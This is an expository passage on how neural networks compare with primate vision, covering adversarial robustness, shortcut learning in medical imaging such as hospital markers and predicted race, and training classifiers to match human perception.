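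In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) tested a form of efficient coding. They trained a small network on short artificial videos, made by gradually shifting and resizing the view of a still picture. The network turns each frame into a vector of length 1. Training averages the vectors for each video and rewards long averages that point in different directions for different videos. An average is longer, up to a length of 1, when the vectors for the video's frames are more alike. Yerxa and colleagues report that the network matched neurons in macaque V1, V2 and V4 better than networks of the same design trained on labels, with or without adversarial training.

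But the training rewards the network for discarding whatever changes between frames, so this isn't compression in the sense of reconstructing a picture. Efficient coding covers several objectives, and they don't all discard the same information.

Labels may still have a role, but they needn't be detailed. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, used existing networks to sort ImageNet pictures into a few broad groups, then trained new networks from scratch to tell the groups apart. With as few as eight groups, the new networks matched late ventral areas in people and macaques at least as well as networks trained on the usual 1,000 classes did. Eight groups give at most 3 bits per picture, compared with about 10 for 1,000 classes. The groups had to be meaningful, though, because networks trained on groups based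 on raw pixel values matched these areas less well than an untrained network did.

### Why an equal match doesn't identify the objective

Two networks can predict a neuron's response equally well even if their units represent different things. Suppose one network has a unit for the brightness on the left of a picture, L, and another for the brightness on the right, R. A second network has units for L + R and L − R. If a neuron responds only to L, the first network predicts its response from one unit, and the second predicts it just as well from half the sum of its two units. We therefore can't tell which network resembles the brain more from how well each predicts the neuron's response.

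Different objectives can also produce similar units because the pictures have the same regularities. Edges, for example, are useful for compressing a photograph, predicting the next frame and recognising a cat. Networks trained without labels may benefit from human choices about their data, since many learn from ImageNet, for which people chose pictures because they showed objects of named classes.

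The design of the network matters too. Mehta and Bonner found that an untrained network matched macaque V1 best. A network can therefore resemble V1 closely without being trained for any objective, which weakens any argument that starts from such a resemblance, including the argument for compression.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of a video, scored highest. But for many brain areas, networks trained to match pictures with text or to recover the three-dimensional layout of a scene did about as well. With the method that fits weighted sums, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, which left little room to distinguish between them.

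Höfling and colleagues therefore added a stricter test. Activity in one person's V1 predicts activity in another person's V1 well and activity in more distant areas less well. Each area has its own such profile, which is very similar from person to person. A network that resembles V1 should have the same profile. None of the 47 networks matched people's profiles as closely as those profiles match each other, and the V-JEPA 2 family did poorly for most areas despite its high scores.

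Even if a network matched the brain perfectly, we would not know whether its objective corresponds to what evolution selected for or to how the brain learns from experience. A network has one objective, which shapes it during training, while evolution shaped the brain before birth and experience shapes it afterwards. For example, evolution might have favoured animals that recognised predators, and done so by giving them brains that learn through prediction.

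### Better classifiers and worse matches

If the ventral stream is optimised to classify objects, more accurate classifiers should match it better. They did for several years, but *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 135 networks with recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two monkeys and found that the most accurate networks matched the recordings less well. One network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses as well as another with 84.9%. Neither training without labels nor adversarial training avoided this trade-off between accuracy and match to the brain.

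The recordings also showed that the neurons responded to the parts of a picture containing faces, other objects or surroundings that often go with faces. By contrast, the best-matching units in highly accurate networks responded strongly to the background. However, each monkey saw only 14 pictures, and the researchers had placed their electrodes in areas that respond to faces.

In 2025 Linsley and colleagues reported the same reversal in larger comparisons. On a public benchmark, networks matched IT better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, then worse as it rose further. Of the networks they tested, 111 were as accurate as people on a version of ImageNet with corrected labels. One 2023 network that surpassed people matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

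Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found a plateau instead of a decline. They trained more than 600 networks themselves, so that differences in training would not confuse the comparison. If C is the amount of computing used in training, in suitable units, the average match with the ventral stream followed

0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

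where 1 would be the best score possible. More computing can therefore never raise the score above 0.48, and each halving of the remaining gap takes about 76 times as much. Networks trained without labels levelled off in the same way. How closely the networks' mistakes resembled those of primates kept improving, with a limit of 1, but the formula for that implies about 100,000 times more computing for each halving of the gap.

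The two groups may disagree because they chose different networks. Linsley and colleagues included networks trained on huge collections from the internet, while Gokce and Schrimpf mostly used ImageNet and a similar collection. Either way, accuracy on photographs no longer predicts how brain-like a network is. This counts against the idea that the ventral stream is simply a very good classifier of photographs. Classification could still be one of the ventral stream's objectives, since a monkey learns from different experience and may need only broad classes.

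### How an unnoticed change moves a neuron

None of these comparisons shows directly whether the brain ignores the small changes that fool networks. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked the neurons themselves. They recorded from 21 sites in the IT of one monkey. For each site i and picture x, they looked for the change δ that moved the response r furthest,

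max |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)| with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and divided the result by how much the site's response normally varied between pictures. The budget ε limits the total change, measured as in the relabelling experiment.

To find these changes, the researchers built a model of the sites from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each day they attacked the model, showed the altered pictures to the monkey for 100 milliseconds each, and used the responses to improve the model. Over six days, the attacks became much more effective. A better model might have found worse changes, so the results are a lower limit.

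The sites responded to changes as small as 1, which is less than turning a single pixel from black to white. Fifty people who saw an original and a picture altered this slightly, one after the other, could tell whether the two were identical only 51% of the time (chance is 50%). A change of about 2.5 to 4 could make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred. Pictures altered by 10 drove 17 sites to an average of 310 pulses per second, compared with 216 for their most preferred category, and usually did not look like anything in that category.

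Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times more sensitive than the monkey's sites, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive. Single neurons in IT are therefore no more robust than units in an adversarially trained network.

A change that people can't detect can still affect neurons at a late stage of the ventral stream, which makes it harder to argue that vision throws such patterns away. The comparison is between a monkey's neurons and people's judgements, but macaques and people have similar visual systems. Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations for why perception still seems robust. Perception may be more fragile than we think, or the brain may correct the errors of single neurons by combining signals from many neurons.

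The second explanation is plausible for attacks on a single site. If a later area averages 100 sites and an attack moves only one of them, the average moves by a hundredth as much. But an attack aimed at the average could move many sites slightly in the same direction, much as many small pixel changes add up in the panda example. The attacks by Gaziv and colleagues are closer to this because they targeted what people reported, though they allowed much larger changes to the image.

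The result also does not show that monkeys use the fragile patterns from the relabelling experiment. The attacks came from a robust network, so they may have strengthened faint versions of features that monkeys already use.

### Vision for action and survival

All three objectives may serve a further one, since natural selection favours only what helps an animal survive and reproduce. The timing in Taylor and colleagues' model fits this. They suggest that an animal needs to know what state the world will be in when it acts, about a tenth of a second later, because its nerves and muscles take time to respond.

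In his interface theory of perception, the psychologist Donald Hoffman draws the much stronger conclusion that selection favours perceptions that guide useful behaviour, and that these need not resemble the world at all. He compares what we see with the icons on a computer screen, where a blue icon helps someone open a file that isn't itself blue.

A small example shows how accuracy and usefulness can differ. Suppose pools hold between 0 and 100 units of water, with every amount equally likely. An animal does best at 50, because a small pool leaves it thirsty and a large one may drown it, so its benefit from a pool with q units is 50 − |q − 50|. It can see only two colours and must choose between two pools. If the colours mean "less than 50" and "more than 50", they don't help it choose, and its average benefit is 25. If one colour means "between 25 and 75" and the other means any other amount,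 its average benefit rises to 31.25. The animal does better with the second set of colours, although they don't let it tell a nearly empty pool from a full one.

Critics object that animals have more than one goal. If the animal also wants fish, and pools with more water have more fish, the second set of colours doesn't help it find them, because pools of either colour hold 50 units of water on average. The first set lets the animal choose the pool with more water. An animal with four colours, one for each quarter of the range, could meet both goals. The more uses an animal has for the same perception, the more it gains from seeing how much water there really is.

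Another objection is that the theory undermines itself. We know about evolution from fossils, animals and experiments, all of which we perceive, so if we can't learn about the world through perception, we have no reason to believe in natural selection. Hoffman replies that his argument relies only on the mathematics of selection. But the mathematics alone can't show that selection shaped human eyes.

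A weaker version of the theory survives these objections. Vision may show us real properties of things, but only those that mattered to our ancestors. Quine could then still appeal to evolution to argue that the features we see are genuine, but it would give him no reason to dismiss features we miss.

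## Medical images in which models find what experts do not see

People label photographs of cats and dogs by looking at them, but the labels for many medical images come from a patient's record, a laboratory test, a biopsy or what happens to the patient later. Human sight therefore doesn't define the right answer for these images, and researchers can check a network's answers even when no expert could work them out from the image.

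Most of these studies evaluate a network by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. If the network scores each image on how likely it is to come from a man, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen man's image scores higher than a randomly chosen woman's. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### A patient's sex in a photograph of the retina

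Eye doctors photograph the retina to look for disease, but they do not learn to tell a patient's sex from the picture. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017; journal version 2018) trained networks to do so on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 both on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank, a British health study, and on 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. Their estimates of the British patients' ages were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age.

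One of the labels recorded whether a patient had a major cardiovascular event within five years after the image was taken. The networks predicted this with an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator. Only 150 test patients had such an event, so both figures are uncertain.

The test patients came from the same two sources as the training patients. In June 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. Two tests followed in 2021. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues trained a network with a tool that requires no programming. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, their network was right for 86.5% of UK Biobank photographs and 78.6%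 of photographs from elsewhere. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues trained on a mixed group of clinic patients and reached an AUC of 0.80 with photographs and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans. So the pattern is not limited to one collection, but networks predict sex less accurately outside the original data.

Finding its anatomical cause has been harder. Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that most influenced their networks' predictions, and ophthalmologists who didn't know what each network was predicting reviewed 100 images. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but the maps for Korot and colleagues' network pointed to the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. Heat maps also don't show which features within an area influenced the prediction.

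Other researchers started from features that eye doctors already measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* follows an earlier study by the same team, which combined several of these features to identify the sex of young adults with an AUC of 0.779. Women's retinas reflected more green and blue, their optic discs were more oval, and one artery ran closer to the fovea. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, object that the team tested about 40 measurements on the same data without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of 1 in 20, about two of the 40 would look significant even if men and women did not differ.

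Delavari and colleagues tried to avoid this. They trained a network only on healthy eyes, so that it could not use diseases more common in one sex. They used its heat maps to form guesses, tested the guesses on 100 new photographs, and then used another 400 to retest the ones that were confirmed. Men's retinas were darker around the optic disc and had more branching blood vessels.

These differences are too small to explain the network results. The largest was 0.3 standard deviations. If a measurement follows a bell curve of equal spread in both sexes and their averages differ by d standard deviations, its AUC is

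Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For d = 0.3 this gives 0.58. Combining n independent measurements of that strength raises d to 0.3 · √n, and an AUC of 0.97 needs a d of about 2.7. That would take roughly 80 such measurements. The network may rely on a large sum of weak patterns, like the one Goh built from pictures of trucks and frogs, or on something stronger that nobody has yet named.

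### Recorded race in X-rays

Radiologists widely believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one, so a prediction is correct if it matches the race in the patient's record.

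They used three large collections of chest X-rays from different American hospitals. The models identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on new patients from the training collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two. On chest CT scans, which build a three-dimensional image from X-rays, the AUC was 0.96 within the training collection and 0.87 and 0.90 on two others.

The researchers then tested possible explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and recorded diseases reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached about 0.65. Clipping the brightest parts of the image, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUC at about 0.95, although some bone may have remained visible. However, a network trained on a set with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding many images,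 so the smaller training set might account for the drop, but disease might also matter more than the other tests suggest.

They also damaged the images, and networks trained on images without their coarse structure still did well when radiologists could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. In an earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (2021), the researchers kept only one narrow band of detail at a time. The AUC for identifying White patients was between 0.84 and 0.87 for five bands from coarse to fine, and 0.75 for the finest band. Blanking out any one of nine squares left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. A network that received only one square scored between 0.60 and 0.88, depending on the square. Even images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels gave about 0.63 to 0.66.

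Blur and noise reduced performance more. Gichoya and colleagues report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred images and 0.74 to 0.80 for noisy ones. But here they altered only the test images, so the network had not trained on blurred or noisy images. The lower scores may partly reflect that unfamiliarity rather than a loss of information.

All this makes it unlikely that the network relies on one organ or one kind of detail. The information could still come from the patient's body or from how staff and machines produced the image, since either could affect the whole picture. Gichoya and colleagues thought image production was not enough to explain the results. In two of the collections, hospitals had imaged all patients in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race", and networks trained on images from a single machine still succeeded. However, staff can use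 many different settings on one machine.

Later work gives more weight to those settings. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites a 2024 article in *Nature Communications* which reports that acquisition parameters, the conditions under which staff take an X-ray, influence how networks recognise race, and that mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias, the tendency to miss disease more often in some groups of patients. It also cites a 2024 article in *eBioMedicine* which reports that altering images during training makes networks worse at detecting race and improves fairness. That finding tempers the conclusion of Gichoya and colleagues that technical attempts to remove racial information were unlikely to succeed. The question was still open in 2026, when researchers were examining how processing an X-ray before it reaches the network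 affects the racial information in it.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for heart ultrasound. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to other institutions. The researchers concluded that the networks were predicting race through known confounders, other characteristics that happen to differ between groups in large populations. This doesn't show that the X-ray networks do the same, but it makes it less plausible that race has a single hidden mark in the body.

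### Networks that learned the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, studied a pattern that did not come from the disease. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The labels came from radiologists' reports, so in this case human vision helped define the right answer.

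The model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same hospitals. On X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, its AUC fell to 0.815. The Indiana collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885, but even 0.885 is well below 0.931.

Most of the difference comes from how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Reports mentioned it for 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of those from the NIH. In the combined test set, this means that about 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one. If someone picks one pneumonia image and one other image at random, the program ranks them correctly 73% of the time because of the hospitals alone. In another 25% of cases both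 images come from the same hospital, and the program has to guess. Its AUC is therefore about

0.73 + 0.25 / 2 ≈ 0.86

which agrees with the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues calculated. The real network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. If it ranks same-hospital pairs that well, instead of guessing, and gets the rest from the hospital, the total comes to about 0.93. So recognising the hospital is enough to explain why the combined score was so much higher than either separate one.

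A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. The markers weren't necessary, though, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

Zech and colleagues also deliberately varied the link between hospital and disease. They drew equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 in the usual test, on new patients from those hospitals, and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the network learned to use the link between hospital and disease, so its AUC rose to 0.899 in the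 usual test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

### COVID-19 and the letters in the corner

In 2020 several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on similar data. Their 408 COVID-19 images came from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 other images came from one American hospital, so any difference between the two sources predicted the disease perfectly.

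The networks lost half their performance on X-rays from Spain. If that means half their advantage over guessing, an AUC near 1 would drop to about 0.75. Training on the Spanish collection and testing on the first collection also produced a large drop, although the Spanish images all came from one region.

DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations. Simpler networks failed in the same way, so network size did not explain the failure. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled as infected may have had nothing visible in their lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

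They then edited the images. When they swapped the left-or-right markers between a COVID-19 image and an uninfected patient's image, the network's odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose about a million-fold. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect. In another patient's image, moving the shoulders to the top, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 collection, raised the odds about 700-fold. These are single examples, but they show directly that features with no bearing on the disease could determine the network's answer.

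Models trained on CT scans had similar problems. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) describes a network whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% when it was tested on another dataset.

### Testing at new hospitals

Researchers can test whether a pattern still works elsewhere without being able to see it. A shortcut based on one hospital's markers should fail at a hospital that uses different ones, while a sign of the disease should still work.

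| Task | Inside the training source | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex from retinal photographs | 86.5% accuracy | 78.6% accuracy |
| Black patients from chest X-rays | AUC 0.98 to 0.99 | AUC 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Black patients from chest CT | AUC 0.96 | AUC 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Pneumonia from chest X-rays | AUC 0.931 | AUC 0.815 |
| COVID-19 from CT | 87.68% accuracy | 56.16% accuracy |

The pneumonia and COVID-19 networks fail the test, but it doesn't separate the cases cleanly. Performance also drops for predicting sex, and it holds up best for predicting recorded race, where the cause of the models' success is least understood.

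A shortcut can go undetected in tests at new hospitals because hospitals use equipment in similar ways. Suppose every hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for 80% of its pneumonia patients, who are often too ill to move, and for 20% of other patients. A program that detects only the machine will rank a pneumonia patient above another patient 64% of the time and tie 32% of the time. Its AUC will therefore be 0.80 at every new hospital, about the same as the Mount Sinai network's on its own patients. At a hospital that used the portable machine for everyone, the program's AUC would fall to 0.5.

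DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network can score well in both by detecting men. A pattern that identifies sex can therefore be a shortcut for diagnosing COVID-19 even if it comes from the patient's body.

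Some shortcuts are easy to see. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Testing the network at a new hospital might not reveal the problem, because drains accompany collapsed lungs there too. Such a network would miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

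The external tests of race prediction were also limited because all three chest X-ray collections came from American hospitals, which may share ways of positioning patients, setting machines and recording race. The models could therefore have succeeded on all three by detecting something in the body or an effect of these shared practices. A test in a country with different equipment and routines would be more informative, but it would also change the population and the meaning of the racial categories.

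A loss of accuracy at a new hospital can also be misleading. Zech and colleagues note that Mount Sinai's labels counted a scan as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, while the other sources' labels were stricter. A network could recognise real signs of pneumonia and still lose accuracy because the new hospital's labels mean something else, its patients have milder disease, or its images are poorer.

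### Removing the suspected cause

A researcher who suspects a cause can remove it while keeping everything else the same. Zech and colleagues did this by equalizing the rates of pneumonia in the two hospitals' data, and DeGrave and colleagues did it by swapping markers. These experiments are more convincing than a drop in accuracy at a new site because they identify the feature responsible.

But they work only for causes that someone has thought of. Zech and colleagues found that networks could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards with 100% accuracy, and then looked through the images by hand. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one of the machines stored its X-rays with black and white reversed. A study of a single hospital would still have contained that difference unless someone had noticed and removed it.

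Covering one region at a time can also miss information that is repeated across an image. If a hospital leaves a trace in 36 regions, covering any one of them barely changes the network's accuracy. That doesn't mean that the trace in that region was unimportant, or that the network doesn't use traces at all. The same is true of the race experiments, in which removing one square at a time made almost no difference. To rule out a cause that affects the whole image, researchers have to remove it everywhere at once.

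Ideally, researchers would test the effect of acquisition settings by X-raying the same patients several times under different settings, but that would expose the patients to extra radiation. They can instead compare patients whose images were taken with the same settings, or use software to simulate a change in settings. The first method leaves fewer images to work with, and the software may not reproduce everything the X-ray machine does.

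Larger networks still have these problems. In 2025, Ramos and colleagues found camera traces in visual encoders. Those traces came from photographs, not X-rays, but the finding gives no reason to expect newer networks to ignore traces of a scanner.

### Looking for a mechanism

A known mechanism can explain why a pattern should hold at new sites. The heart's structure changes with age and differs between men and women, and doctors can measure these differences with ultrasound. Networks trained to predict age and sex from heart ultrasound also worked at other institutions. Predictions of race carried over poorly, and standard heart measurements hardly differ between racial groups.

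Knowing the mechanism can also show that a pattern is an artefact in Buckner's sense. The metal marker has a clear physical explanation, which is that a technician put it there. So the explanation has to connect the pattern to what the label describes, not just to the image.

A proposed cause must be strong enough to explain the network's accuracy. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations around the optic disc explains very little of an AUC of 0.97 for detecting sex, even if a heat map over the disc makes the explanation plausible. Researchers should check how much of the accuracy remains once they control for the proposed cause, or they may stop at the first explanation that sounds right.

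The lack of a known mechanism is only weak evidence that a pattern isn't genuine. Networks could predict sex from retinal images before Delavari and colleagues had measured any of the differences between men's and women's retinas, but those differences already existed. I think the retinal pattern is probably mostly anatomical, because it holds in images from other sites, it appears in healthy eyes, and men's and women's retinas differ measurably. The evidence on race doesn't yet support such a judgement, since body composition, disease and acquisition settings may all contribute to the predictions.

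### What people have learned to see

Researchers have identified some of the differences between men's and women's retinas, such as the shape of the optic disc and the number of vessel branches. A person can look for these, but this does not show that an ophthalmologist can now tell a patient's sex at a glance. Delavari and colleagues confirmed differences in averages that software measured over hundreds of photographs, and each difference is too small to reveal much about a single patient. Researchers have not isolated a pattern that a radiologist could learn to recognize for race.

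Shortcuts are the clearest cases of people learning to recognise what a network had used. Once Zech and colleagues knew that networks could identify the department that had taken an X-ray, they found the reversed colours and distinctive text in the images. Anyone can recognise these immediately once someone points them out. A radiologist who learned to do so would identify the department as well as the network does, but would not become better at diagnosing pneumonia.

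## What happens when classifiers are trained to follow human perception

Researchers can test whether human vision is a good standard by training networks to rely on the same features people do. If those features keep working in new conditions, the networks should perform better in those conditions. But they should become less accurate if people overlook real information.

### The gains and costs of adversarial training

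Adversarial training copies a single human trait, which is that people give the same answer when a picture changes slightly. It looks for the network settings θ that achieve

min_θ E[max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Here f_θ is the network with settings θ, x is a picture with label y, L is the loss, and δ is any change within the budget. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Ordinary training minimises the same average with δ fixed at zero.

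After this training, fooling the classifier often takes changes large enough to alter what the picture shows. The online essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an attack on a network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist such attacks, using the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. The attack turned a 9 into a 7 or a 4 by deleting part of its loop. Gaziv and colleagues used similarly trained networks to alter images in ways that changed what people reported seeing.

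The main drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues set a record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, beating the previous best on RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened networks, by nearly three points. Their network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was about six points below the best achieved by any network, which was close to 100%. RobustBench scores networks with AutoAttack, a set of four attack programs, so its figures are upper limits that a better attack could lower.

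If fragile patterns carry real information about the label, hardened networks should lose some accuracy by giving them up. But between 2017 and 2024 the clean accuracy of these networks rose along with their robust accuracy, so the early ones must have lost some accuracy because of how researchers trained them, and not only because they gave up useful patterns.

Adversarial training also needs far more computing. With the usual ten-step attack, each training step costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted the formula

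loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of settings in the network, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited training pictures of perfect quality. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. The prediction extends a curve well beyond the networks used to fit it, and a better training method could change the curve. Bartoldson and colleagues themselves beat the previous record by about one point with a network less than a third of the size, using the same amount of computing.

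### Shape and texture

Another human trait that researchers have tried to copy is the preference for shape over texture, which networks trained on ImageNet tend to reverse.

In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) argues that this difference helps explain adversarial examples. Far more pixels show an object's texture than lie on its outline, so a network that builds its answer from small neighbouring areas will tend to favour texture. A small perturbation can disturb the texture while leaving the outline almost intact. Borji therefore suggests developing networks on sketches, which have little texture to learn from.

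The evidence gives this idea only limited support. By 2021, larger training sets had made networks rely more on shape, but small perturbations could still fool vision-language models in 2026. Training networks to rely less on texture also did not make Feather and colleagues' metamers easier to recognise. A network can apparently learn to use outlines and still respond to fragile patterns.

The preference for shape also doesn't separate genuine features from false ones. A cat's fur is a texture, but people can see it and it is part of the cat, while a garden statue can have a cat's outline without being a cat. Borji wants networks to match the correct label, which may come from experts or physical measurements, rather than copy every human answer. He treats human vision as a guide to features that are likely to be robust.

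### Showing a network where people look

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used records from two online games of which parts of a picture people consider important. One player clicked on the parts of a photograph that seemed most useful for recognising the object, and a partner who saw only those parts tried to name it. People tended to choose the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

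For each of 84 networks, the researchers calculated how sensitive the network's answer was to a change in each pixel. They compared the resulting map with the map of human clicks and divided the match by how well people's maps matched each other. DenseNet121 had the best match, at 38%. The match got worse among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy on ImageNet, 85.8%, but its match was only 22%, no better than that of a network with 63% accuracy. Only 42 networks matched people's maps better than the average of all the human maps did, and that average is little more than a blob in the middle of the picture.

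Fel and colleagues then added a second term to the training loss:

classification loss + λ · Σ ‖network's map − people's map‖

The sum covers several versions of the maps, from sharp to blurred, so a network's map counts as a partial match if it highlights roughly the right place. Before comparing the maps, the program puts them on the same scale and keeps only the areas of above-average importance. The researchers trained several standard network designs with the extra term, and these versions were both more accurate on ImageNet and closer to people.

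So classifiers can be trained to follow people without losing accuracy. The better match is less surprising, because the new training directly rewards the same measure the researchers used to test it. In the larger of the two games, which supplied maps for almost 200,000 pictures, the partner who guessed the object was a neural network, so players may have learned to click on whatever helped that network. The smaller game, in which both players were people, showed the same decline among accurate networks, but it covered only 200 pictures.

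These maps record where people look but not which pattern they use there. A network could focus on a cat's face and still classify the cat by a pattern in the fur that nobody notices. The method could stop a network from relying on a hospital's metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, but it would be less effective against a trace the scanner leaves across the lungs.

### Teaching a network what people find alike

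In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried to copy human judgements of similarity instead. They started from a collection of people's answers about which of three pictures was the odd one out. Most networks handle fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, better than broad ones. One large network represented lizards as similar to certain plants and fruits, because the pictures shared textures, colours or backgrounds.

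There were too few human answers to retrain a large network directly. The researchers therefore adjusted one existing network, the teacher, until it chose the same odd one out as people 61.7% of the time. People's disagreements with each other limit the best possible score to about 67%. The teacher then judged a much larger number of triplets from ImageNet, giving each of the three possible answers a probability. Other networks learned to reproduce those probabilities by reducing a standard measure of the difference,

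Σ p · log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for an answer and q is the other network's. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other network's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the difference is about 0.2. It is zero when they agree exactly. Learning probabilities also shows the network which triplets people find hard.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the results on new human answers, where guessing gives 33%.

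| Kind of comparison | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across the edge of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The retrained networks can score higher than people because the test compares each answer with the majority's, and individual people often disagree with the majority. Two general-purpose systems from Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better networks had before retraining, so more general training had not closed the gap.

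The retrained networks also did better on ordinary tasks. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons when they learned a new class from a single labelled picture. It also improved when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, such as other breeds of dog. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong.

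This gives some support to Quine's argument that human judgements of similarity track something outside us, since copying them helped networks in conditions they hadn't trained on. But part of the gain may have come from the teacher, itself a large network, passing on things it had learned without human help. The tests also provide little evidence about adversarial examples, because Muttenthaler and colleagues use "robustness" to mean performance on difficult photographs, not resistance to an attacker who can adjust every pixel. A network may learn that lizards are more like dogs than like fruit and still mistake an altered photograph of a lizard for a fruit.

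### A classifier modelled on eye movements

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) imitated how people see rather than using their answers. The eyes constantly make tiny movements, and the image is sharp only at the centre of vision, so the brain receives many slightly different versions of an object. Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave a network each CIFAR-10 picture at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4. They added random noise to each version, shifted it a little, and varied its contrast and colour.

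They also noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, its earlier layers often still respond as if to a dog. They therefore trained a small classifier on each of several layers and combined the predictions with a rule they call CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer.

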